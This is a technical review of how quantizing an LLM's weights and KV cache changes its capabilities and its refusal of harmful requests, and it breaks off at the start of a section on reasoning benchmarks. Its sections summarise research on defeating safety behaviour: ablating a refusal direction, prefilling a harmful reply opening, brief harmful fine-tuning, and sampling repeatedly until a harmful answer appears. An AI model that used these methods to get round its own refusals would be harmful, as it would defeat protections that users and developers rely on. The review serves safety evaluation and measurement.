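# Effects of Weight and Cache Quantization on Language Model Capability and Safety Behaviour

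## How quantization works and how a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train and evaluate a large language model using 16 bits for each of its numbers, but many people use a smaller copy. A hosting company may serve an 8-bit version to fit more customers on each machine, and someone with a laptop may download a 4-bit version because the original would not fit in memory. Quantization produces these copies by rounding each number to one of a small set of allowed values, so that it takes fewer bits to store. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes the typical 4-bit copy as about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable. Often a third party makes the copy with a single command, and usually nobody checks anything except its capability.

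A developer therefore publishes safety results for a model whose numbers differ from those in the user's copy. Whether a model can lose safety behaviour when it is quantized depends on how rounding changes the numbers and how they encode the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Here, "full precision" means the 16-bit version (BF16 or FP16), and a "build" is a quantized copy made with a specific method and settings.

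### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are the same for every user and prompt, and they make up the file that people download. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and multiplies it by one weight matrix after another, layer by layer, until the last layer scores every possible next token. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ with every input, and most of them have no further use after the model produces the next token. The exceptions are the key and value vectors, which each layer computes for each token and uses again for every later token. The model keeps them in memory throughout the conversation, in a store called the KV cache.

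Smaller weights save both memory and time. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang et al., 2023) showed that on a consumer graphics card, speed is limited by this fetching, not by the arithmetic. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the data fetched to a quarter, and the paper's software ran more than three times as fast as a common 16-bit implementation. Smaller activations save little memory, but they let the chip do the multiplications in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster. This helps on a server that handles many requests at once.

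Engineers abbreviate these choices. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both, sometimes with INT or FP added to distinguish integers from floating-point numbers. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) found W4A16 cheapest when requests arrive one at a time and W8A8 better for large, continuously refilled batches. These abbreviations leave out the KV cache, whose precision is set separately.

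How much the cache matters is a question of arithmetic. Take Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta that many quantization studies use. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, and each layer divides a vector of 4,096 numbers among 32 attention heads, which makes 128 numbers per head. Keys and values exist for only 8 heads per layer, because each set serves four attention heads, an arrangement that Meta adopted partly to keep the cache small. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, one token costs

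2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

which is 128 KiB. With a full context of 131,072 tokens the cache comes to 16 GiB. That is slightly more than the weights, which take up about 15 GiB. Storing the cache in an 8-bit format halves it to 8 GiB. A server also needs a separate cache for every conversation, though only one copy of the weights, so with many long conversations the cache is where most of the memory goes.

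### Rounding, and the damage one large number can do

The basic operation has three steps: divide by a scale, round to an integer, and multiply by the scale again when the number is needed. For a weight w and a scale s,

q = round(w / s), and the restored weight is ŵ = s × q.

The file holds only the integer q and the scale s. With four bits, q can take sixteen values, from −8 to 7. A common way to choose s is to divide the largest weight in the group by 7, so that this weight maps to the end of the range.

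A large weight can increase the rounding error of smaller weights that share its scale. Suppose four weights, 0.02, −0.11, 0.07 and 0.70, share a scale s. The largest, 0.70, maps to 7, so s is 0.1. Dividing the weights by s gives 0.2, −1.1, 0.7 and 7, which round to 0, −1, 1 and 7. The restored weights are therefore 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The large weight is exact, but the smallest has become 0 and 0.07 has grown by more than 40%. Without the large weight, the largest magnitude is 0.11, so the scale drops to about 0.016 and the other three weights are restored as roughly 0.016, −0.11 and 0.063.

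The error on any one weight is at most half the scale, as long as the weight lies within the range. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation for the variance of this error, about s²/12, where s is the scale. One extra bit roughly halves the scale, which cuts the variance by about a factor of four. Smaller groups also reduce the error, because an outlier then enlarges the scale for fewer weights. Common group sizes are 32, 64 and 128 weights. However, each group needs storage for its scale, and often for an offset that shifts the grid when the group is not centred on zero. In the 4-bit format that Kaya studied, these extras bring the total to 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and to 5 bits with groups of 32.

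Activations are harder to round than weights because their outliers are far larger. Kurtić and colleagues cite values up to 100 times the average. These outliers tend to fall in the same few coordinates, called outlier channels, which also appear in the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) lists four ways to assign scales in the cache: per layer, per token, per channel, or per group of channels. With a single scale per layer, the outlier channels determine the step size, so an ordinary channel may span only two or three steps. Finer scales avoid this but require more memory and computation.

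### FP8, INT4 and the 4-bit floating-point formats

INT4, the format in the example, spaces its sixteen values evenly. A floating-point format divides its bits between an exponent, which gives the rough size of a number, and a mantissa, which places the number between one power of two and the next. Its values are therefore close together near zero and further apart away from it, which suits weights and activations fairly well because most of them are small.

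Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, proposed two 8-bit floating-point formats. E4M3, with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, has eight steps between each power of two and the next and reaches 448. E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit, so it has only four steps per power of two but reaches 57,344. They recommended E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2 for gradients, which are used only in training. Both formats usually need a scale. In one test, they converted a 1.3-billion-parameter model to E4M3 without separate scales, including the connections that carry activations past each layer. Its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts reference text (lower is better), rose from 10.19 to 12.59.

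Operators of real servers face the same choices. vLLM, a popular open-source server program, can store the cache in either E4M3 or E5M2, according to its documentation page *Quantized KV Cache*. It can also skip calibration and set every scale to 1.0, although the documentation recommends estimating the scales from a dataset. Two servers that both advertise an "FP8 cache" may therefore round quite differently.

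Four bits can hold a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which gives possible magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes two formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, that share these values but differ in their scales. MXFP4 has one power-of-two scale for every 32 numbers, for a total of 4.25 bits per number. NVFP4, from the chipmaker Nvidia, has one scale for every 16 numbers, stored in E4M3, for a total of 4.5 bits per number. NVFP4 also has a scale for the whole tensor (the entire array of numbers), as *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) notes.

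The four weights from the example show what these differences do. The table treats them as one block and ignores NVFP4's tensor-wide scale.

| | INT4 | INT4 without the outlier | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −0.1 | −0.11 | −0.125 | −0.117 |
| 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | – | 0.75 | 0.703 |

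Both floating-point formats represent 0.07 more accurately than INT4 does, because their grid is finer near zero. None of the formats preserves 0.02 while the outlier is present. MXFP4 also misrepresents the outlier, since no power-of-two scale puts 0.70 exactly on a grid point, whereas NVFP4's finer scale comes close. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes this as a guarantee that at least one number in sixteen keeps nearly 8-bit precision. On real models, Egiazarian and colleagues found that both formats lose some accuracy, with a relative drop of around 10% for MXFP4 under existing methods, and concluded that 4-bit floating point is not automatically better than INT4.

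### Methods for choosing the rounded values

A format fixes which values are available, and the method decides which of them each weight gets. The obvious method is round-to-nearest, which the example used. It needs no data and takes very little time. It works well for weights at 8 bits, but Kurtić and colleagues note that it struggles at 4 bits.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is designed to preserve each layer's output rather than its individual weights. It runs a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model, then rounds the layer's weights one column at a time. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining ones to cancel as much of the resulting error as possible.

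AWQ builds on Lin and colleagues' observation that between 0.1% and 1% of the weights matter much more than the rest, and that these weights multiply large activations. Before rounding, AWQ scales the important weights up and the matching activations down by the same factor. This leaves their product unchanged but reduces the relative rounding error on those weights. In a 3-bit test on OPT-6.7B, an older model, doubling the weights in the top 1% of channels reduced perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 at full precision.

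People who run models on their own computers mostly use a different set of formats. GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary hardware, supports a family of number formats. Q8_0 stores weights as 8-bit integers in blocks of 32, with one scale per block. Q4_K_M arranges weights in blocks of 256, divides these into smaller groups whose scales are also compressed, and keeps selected parts of the model at higher precision. The M stands for the medium variant. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kurt measured a reduction in file size of 46.9% for Q8_0 and 69.4% for Q4_K_M. Q4_K_M therefore uses about 4.9 bits per weight, not 4.

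All of these are post-training methods, which round the weights of a finished model. The alternative, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding during training and takes more compute. The label "4-bit" therefore doesn't fully specify how a model was quantized. Two builds of the same size, from the same original, can round a given weight in opposite directions because their makers chose different methods, group sizes or calibration texts.

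### Where refusal comes from

None of these methods treats the weights behind refusal differently from any others. Models also learn to refuse late in training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and this model has no particular reluctance to help with anything. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that, when given 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful output 68.6% of the time and the chat version never did.

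The difference comes from a second phase of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, the developer trains the model to favour replies that people, or a model used in their place, rate as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a learned reward score, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

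Qi and colleagues argue that this phase mainly changes the first few words of a model's replies. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Once a refusal has begun, ordinary language prediction is nearly enough to finish it, so a model can look safe even if training changes little beyond those opening words. They then compared the chat and base models token by token along harmful answers and found that the two models' predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

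Their explanation seems plausible. People who write example replies for fine-tuning do not start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse, so the data contains no such cases. RLHF scores the model on its own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalized for a harmful opening because it rarely produces one. A chat model therefore learns little about how to recover from a harmful opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which chat models continued it rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

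A few updates to the weights can also undo the training. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%. This result does not predict the effect of quantization, because fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction chosen for its effect, while ordinary rounding error has no chosen direction. But it does mean that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, and rounding can change one of those tokens if the leading candidates were close in probability.

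The depth of the effect depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a staged version suppress the tokens of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the staged version suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Results from older chat models may therefore overstate the problem for newer models trained with the staged version.

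### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look for refusal inside the model. For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and test whether the points for harmful requests lie to one side of the points for harmless ones.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, averaged them again over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted. The result is a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best in validation tests. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, then

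x′ = x − (x · r) r

removes from an activation x whatever part of it points along r, and leaves the rest alone. With this part removed throughout the model, the chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and the models refused harmless requests as well. One of them declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

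Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction, though a single direction remains a good first approximation for whether a model refuses a harmful request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In the model they examined most closely, the directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), but pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more of every kind of request. Removing the safety direction was more selective, and left 30% to 50% of refusals in place for requests that were merely incomplete or impossible. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark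 paper on safety across languages, summarizes two other corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

Rounding could affect refusal more than general ability. Xu and colleagues argue, for the KV cache, that perplexity reflects the whole space of activations while refusal depends on a small part of it, so an error that is negligible on average can still be large in that part. Their argument shows only that this is possible. How much of the error falls along the refusal direction depends on the model and the build, and must be measured.

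### Measuring refusal

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when an attack is used, such as a jailbreak prompt written to get around the safety training. Qi and colleagues use that term only for tests with an attack, and call the share that get a harmful answer without one the harmfulness rate, but usage varies between papers.

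The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a damaged model may answer a harmful request with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute but does not show whether the rest of the reply is harmful or even coherent, so they had a second model judge the content. Kaya notes that phrase-matching fails altogether in tests that supply the opening of the reply, because it relies on that opening.

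Over-refusal is the opposite failing, and its rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Testers look for it with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Kaya used the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test set and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The refusal rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate, because a build that declines more harmful requests than the original may be declining more requests of every kind. In the steering experiments of Joad and colleagues, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together.

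## Why tiny numerical differences change a model's answers

A refusal rate counts whole replies, but a model generates each reply one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and under greedy decoding it picks the token with the highest logit. The decision margin is the difference between the two highest logits. Rounding the weights shifts all the logits slightly. Usually the same token still has the highest logit, but occasionally a different token does, and the reply changes.

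### When an error flips a token

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that the chosen token changes if and only if a competing token's logit gains more on the leader's than the original gap between them. In practice the competitor is nearly always the runner-up, because the typical error per logit (about 0.026 in that paper's tests) is too small to lift the third-place token into first. The gap between the top two logits predicted which tokens would change, differing 150-fold between those that changed and those that did not, whereas the size of the error accumulated inside the network was not predictive.

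A simple model puts numbers on this. Let m be the margin at full precision, and suppose that rounding adds a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The choice flips when the error is negative and larger than the margin, which has probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 0.3. A margin of 0.4, which makes the leader about 1.5 times as likely as the runner-up, flips about 9% of the time. A margin of 2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely, flips less than once in ten billion. Since each extra bit roughly halves σ, one more would cut the 9% to 0.4%, and one fewer would raise it to 25%.

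*QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark for bias in quantized models, inverts this formula to find the fewest bits that keep a given behaviour stable. It concludes that no single bit width is safe for every behaviour, because margins differ between behaviours, and it treats refusal as having wide margins. That may well be true of most plainly harmful requests, but the borderline requests are the ones at risk, and an average margin doesn't show how many of them there are.

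The normal curve is an approximation that works because the error in a margin is the sum of many small contributions from individual weights. *QuantiBias* notes that the approximation is accurate when no small group of weights dominates the sum. The same paper derives a much larger worst-case shift when an adversary chooses the rounding.

Measurements support the formula fairly well. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested it on reward models, which score replies during preference training. Six of them were stored in NF4, a 4-bit format whose values follow a normal distribution. Their flip rates, measured over 6,765 comparisons per model, were close to the predicted curve across three orders of magnitude. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had a margin below 2σ. The formula predicted too many flips in four further tests, and the paper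 treats it as a heuristic. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studied models that fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It found that about half of choices flipped when the margin was below 0.1 (47% in one model and 51% in another).

A single flipped token can change the rest of a reply because the model conditions every later token on it. If each token had an independent 1% chance of flipping, a 100-token reply would stay unchanged only 37% of the time. Many flips are harmless, such as "large" in place of "big". Flips in the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request are more serious, because Qi and colleagues found that those tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

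### Flips that equal accuracy hides

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that quantization can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its benchmark score. The study compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized copies and counted flips, meaning answers that went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations kept flips negligible. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

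Gains and losses in correct answers nearly cancel, even though a model usually has more correct answers to lose than incorrect ones to fix, and a changed wrong answer on a four-option question may still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the difference in probability between the two most probable options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the top margin of Llama-2-70B averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. One 4-bit build changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

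Suppose the model had got 600 of 1,000 questions right. It would lose 30 correct answers and change about 53 incorrect ones. If a third of those 53 changed to the correct option, it would gain 18, and accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points even though 48 answers had switched between correct and incorrect. In their data, more than a third usually changed to the correct option, because the remaining options are not equally likely, so gains and losses were even closer.

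Harder tasks produced more flips. A 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one method flipped between 12% and 30% of answers. An 8-bit method can also change more answers than a 4-bit one. SmoothQuant, which rounds both activations and weights to 8 bits, changed 36.4% of Yi-34B's correct MMLU answers, while AWQ with 4-bit weights changed 3.4%.

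Perplexity, like accuracy, can hide changes in a model's output. It averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens, so symmetric errors in those values cancel however large they are. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting flips and KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) adds that flips should be split by direction, since two builds with the same number of flips can have different numbers of losses.

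Flips in opposite directions should cancel out much less for refusal. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, 990 responses can flip to compliance and only 10 can flip to refusal. Random numerical errors would therefore mostly lower the refusal rate, though wide margins may keep the number of flips small.

Flips also tend to repeat mistakes that the original model already makes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined quantized models that call software tools and sometimes invent tools that don't exist. The pattern of failures before and after quantization correlated at 0.97, and only 0.18% of failures were new. This fits the margin account, in which a flip selects the second most likely token, which the original model already picks occasionally. If refusal works the same way, the requests most worth testing on quantized copies are those that the full-precision model usually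 refuses but occasionally answers.

### Does rounding push margins in one direction?

The formula assumes that errors raise and lower margins equally often. *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) proposes instead that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports that this fitted shrinkage predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. Proportional shrinkage cannot flip a decision by itself, because 90% of a positive margin is still positive. It would cause flips by making some margins small enough for the random part of the error to reverse.

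*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) found no such pull among narrow margins. In a typical configuration, 50.4% of the shifts in these margins were downward. The two results may be compatible, because a 10% shrinkage takes 0.2 off a margin of 2 but only 0.02 off a margin of 0.2, and noise would easily hide the smaller change.

Almeida Felicio compared the token-by-token predictions of 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with those of the originals on the same text. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The median ratio was 1.05, so if compression moves 3% of the probability on average, about 3% of top choices change. KL divergence was a less reliable guide, because the number of changed top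 choices at a given KL value varied fourfold across models and texts.

The study also found that the usual compression methods disturbed the margins in nearly the same way as random noise of equal overall size. This is some evidence that ordinary rounding error does not push answers in any particular direction. However, the texts were maths problems, exam questions and encyclopedia articles, so the result may not hold for refusals.

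### Where the simple theory fails

All of this assumes small errors. At 2 bits per weight, 94% to 100% of top choices changed in Almeida Felicio's tests, and the relation between KL divergence and flips no longer held. Rababah and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, also found abrupt breakpoints at low bit widths rather than a steady decline. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, tested a theory that the divergence grows with the square of the weight error. The theory can fail when the error is too large for the approximation or when a few rare sequences dominate the average.

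In very small models, quantization can make answers less stable even when the margin is wide. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders and counted how often the answer changed. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, pairs of orderings gave different answers 72% of the time on the questions with the narrowest margins and never on those with the widest. With 4-bit weights, the figures were 79% and 51%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did better, with 17% disagreement on its widest-margin questions. The rounded 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers probably changed so often because it favours one answer position whatever the question is, though the paper did not test this.

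The size of the error also varies between inputs, so a fixed σ is too simple. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 10,000 web documents and measured how much worse they predicted the text after quantization to 3 or 4 bits. Different quantization methods tended to produce large errors on the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 between the errors of two methods. The sets of worst-hit documents overlapped about ten times as much as expected by chance. Switching methods at the same bit width may therefore leave large errors on much the same inputs.

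Chang and colleagues trace this to the activations that each layer passes on. Documents with large errors have fewer outliers in these activations, and so a smaller overall magnitude, which is surprising because outliers make rounding less accurate. The cause is a normalization step before the next set of weights, which rescales every activation vector to a standard size and damps the coordinates with the largest outliers. A vector with few outliers is relatively large after this step, so it amplifies the rounding errors in the weights. This repeats at each layer.

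Restoring parts of a quantized model to full precision can show where the damage accumulates. In a 3-bit build of Mistral-12B, perplexity on the worst-hit documents was 8.67, against 5.60 at full precision. Returning the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05. Supplying full-precision outputs for the gates in the upper layers, which control what each layer's feed-forward part passes on, lowered it to 6.13. The errors in the late layers came mostly from earlier layers, so protecting the late layers' weights did little good.

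The vulnerable documents covered all 24 topics in the study's classification and did not look unusual. Rare text was affected less than average. In a test of factual recall, a 3-bit Mistral-12B lost more than 10 points of accuracy on moderately popular entities and less on the most obscure. It is therefore hard to guess from a prompt's content whether quantization will affect the answer. However, the study mainly measured the probability of web text, so it doesn't show that refusals fail on the same inputs under every quantization method.

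### Different answers from the same weights

A model can give different answers with the same weights because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can represent only every second whole number. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 258. Graphics chips usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the discrepancies smaller but does not remove them.

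Each logit depends on sums over thousands of terms, which a program called a kernel splits among the chip's many processors. The best split depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work and how many requests the server is handling together. Some software also tries several versions of a kernel when it starts and keeps whichever ran fastest, so tiny differences in timing can change the order of additions. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a vLLM bug report in which greedy output changed between restarts for this reason, while processes that had ended up with the same configuration agreed bit for bit.

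According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) traced differences between runs on the same server mainly to changes in the batch. The same request can get a different answer depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab and He released batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. These kernels remove one cause of differences, but results can still differ between two kinds of chip or two unrelated kernels.

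Long reasoning gives small differences more chances to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reported accuracy swings of up to 9% from changes in the number of chips, their type and the batch size, according to Blagojevich and Sunderland. Many of the quantized builds described above lost less accuracy than that, so a single benchmark run on each version can easily mislead.

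Tiny numerical differences can change an answer partly because the top two candidate tokens sometimes have exactly the same logit. BF16 logits can only take values spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, and Almeida Felicio found exact ties at a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps. At that rate, a 500-token reply would contain about six ties, and a change in the arithmetic could alter which token is chosen at any of them.

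Developers can train a model to have wider margins, but this can make it less accurate. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) used such training to reduce the flips that batching causes. Flips became rarer, but the median gap at which they occurred was 0.125 both before and after training. The training moved decisions away from the boundary without changing the hardware noise. Accuracy on 1,319 maths problems fell steadily as the target margin grew.

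### How large the noise is beside quantization

Blagojevich and Sunderland used the same questions to measure these sources of noise and the effect of quantization. They tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. These models pick one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 banking requests a customer is making or whether a software agent should call a tool. They took the first 200 records from each of twelve public tasks, 2,400 in all, and ran every configuration on one Nvidia machine. They served the models with vLLM, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's transformers library.

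The table shows the number and share of the 2,400 decisions that changed. The first eight rows involve no change of precision and together make up the noise floor. The last four rows compare a quantized build with the 16-bit model on the same serving program.

| What changed | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
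| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| transformers to llama.cpp, BF16 | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| transformers to vLLM, BF16 | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
| Batch size 1 to 8, BF16 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
| Different kernel, BF16 | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| Quantization to Q8_0 | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| Quantization to FP8 | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
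| Quantization to Q4_K_M | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| Quantization to NVFP4 | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

The 4-bit effects clearly exceed all the noise. The 8-bit effects do so in 29 of 32 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involve Q8_0. The differences in the kernel row can go unnoticed, because the transformers library chose between implementations based on which software packages it could load, and the version in the study did not report which one it had used.

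Before analysing any quantization results, Blagojevich and Sunderland made five predictions, two of which failed. They expected FP8 to be indistinguishable from restarting the 16-bit server, but on Clef-flash it changed 51 decisions and the restart changed none. They also expected changing the serving program to matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization, but it mattered less. Both predictions failed again on the larger model. The common assumption that 8-bit builds are equivalent to the original within noise does not hold for these models, although the differences are small.

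The noise grew as precision fell on Clef-flash, but on Clef the FP8 server was the steadiest of the three vLLM versions. A third instance of Clef's NVFP4 build differed from the first on 22 decisions and from the second on only 4. The three instances differed from the 16-bit reference on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, so restarting changed which near ties flipped but had little effect on the total.

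On the full set of 31,275 questions, accuracy again did not show most of the changes in answers. Clef's Q4_K_M build changed 1,000 answers: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The net loss was six questions, or 0.02 percentage points. In the same format, Clef-flash lost a net 114 questions, with 527 answers going from right to wrong. NVFP4 measurably lowered both models' accuracy, by 0.95 points for Clef-flash and 0.65 for Clef.

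Most of the changes were on questions where the original was unsure, as the margin account predicts. The original Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these included all of Q8_0's flips, 98% of FP8's and 86% of NVFP4's. The 4-bit NVFP4 build of Clef also flipped 28 of the 19,233 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

One task somewhat resembles refusal because the model must recognize requests that fall outside its list. On Clef-flash, the 4-bit builds changed 2.0% to 2.6% of decisions on these requests, but only 0.2% on ordinary ones. The changes went both ways, so the share of outside requests that the builds recognized did not measurably fall. FP8 changed fewer decisions but lowered that share by 0.66 percentage points.

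These figures come from two models of one family on one machine, and most of the restart figures are based on a single pair of runs. The models choose an option in one pass without writing any text. A chat model has many more opportunities to diverge, so neither the noise floor nor the size of the quantization effect can be applied directly to written refusals.

### Seeds, temperature and repeated runs

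Chat services often sample from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the top token. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its logit and T is a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures make the top token more likely, and T = 0 means always choosing it, which is called greedy decoding. The random draws depend on a starting number called the seed, so the same weights and prompt can produce a refusal with one seed and a harmful answer with another.

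Suppose, as an idealized case, that a reply can open in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and one to compliance, and that the refusal's logit is higher by 2. Greedy decoding refuses every time. Sampling refuses 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 88% at a temperature of 1. Someone who sends the request ten times has a 17% chance of getting at least one harmful answer at 0.5 and a 72% chance at 1. A model that passes a test with greedy decoding can therefore still comply fairly often when its replies are sampled.

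Rounding can also change how often a sampled reply complies, even when the greedy answer stays the same. If rounding reduces the margin in favour of refusal from 2 to 1.5, the model still refuses under greedy decoding, but at T = 1 the chance of compliance rises from 12% to 18%. An error of the same size in the other direction lowers it to 8%. The average of the two is 13%, so even errors that are equally likely to go either way make the less likely reply slightly more common. A change in the margin from 0.1 to −0.1 flips the greedy answer but changes the sampled probabilities by only 5 percentage points.

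Repeated runs are useful for both kinds of test if greedy tests are repeated across server restarts and sampled tests across seeds. Repeating a greedy test on a running server may reveal no noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that one FP8 server reproduced its output bit for bit, while a fresh server with identical settings produced logits that differed by up to 0.94. They recommend restarting each quantized build more than once and reporting the largest difference, since a single restart of Clef's NVFP4 build could have understated the noise more than fivefold. With sampling, a tester needs many seeds per prompt for both the original model and the quantized build, to compare two probabilities instead of two single replies.

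Such repeats can show that a difference is larger than the test's noise. They cannot identify its cause if the serving program changed along with the weights, and they will not reveal a coding error that corrupts the output the same way every time. A flip count above the noise floor also does not show whether the build became less safe. That requires counting the refusals lost and gained, and an 8-bit build can serve as an additional comparison for refusal. Extra seeds make the estimate for each tested prompt more precise, but only more prompts can reduce uncertainty about requests outside the test.

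## Benchmark experiments on reasoning

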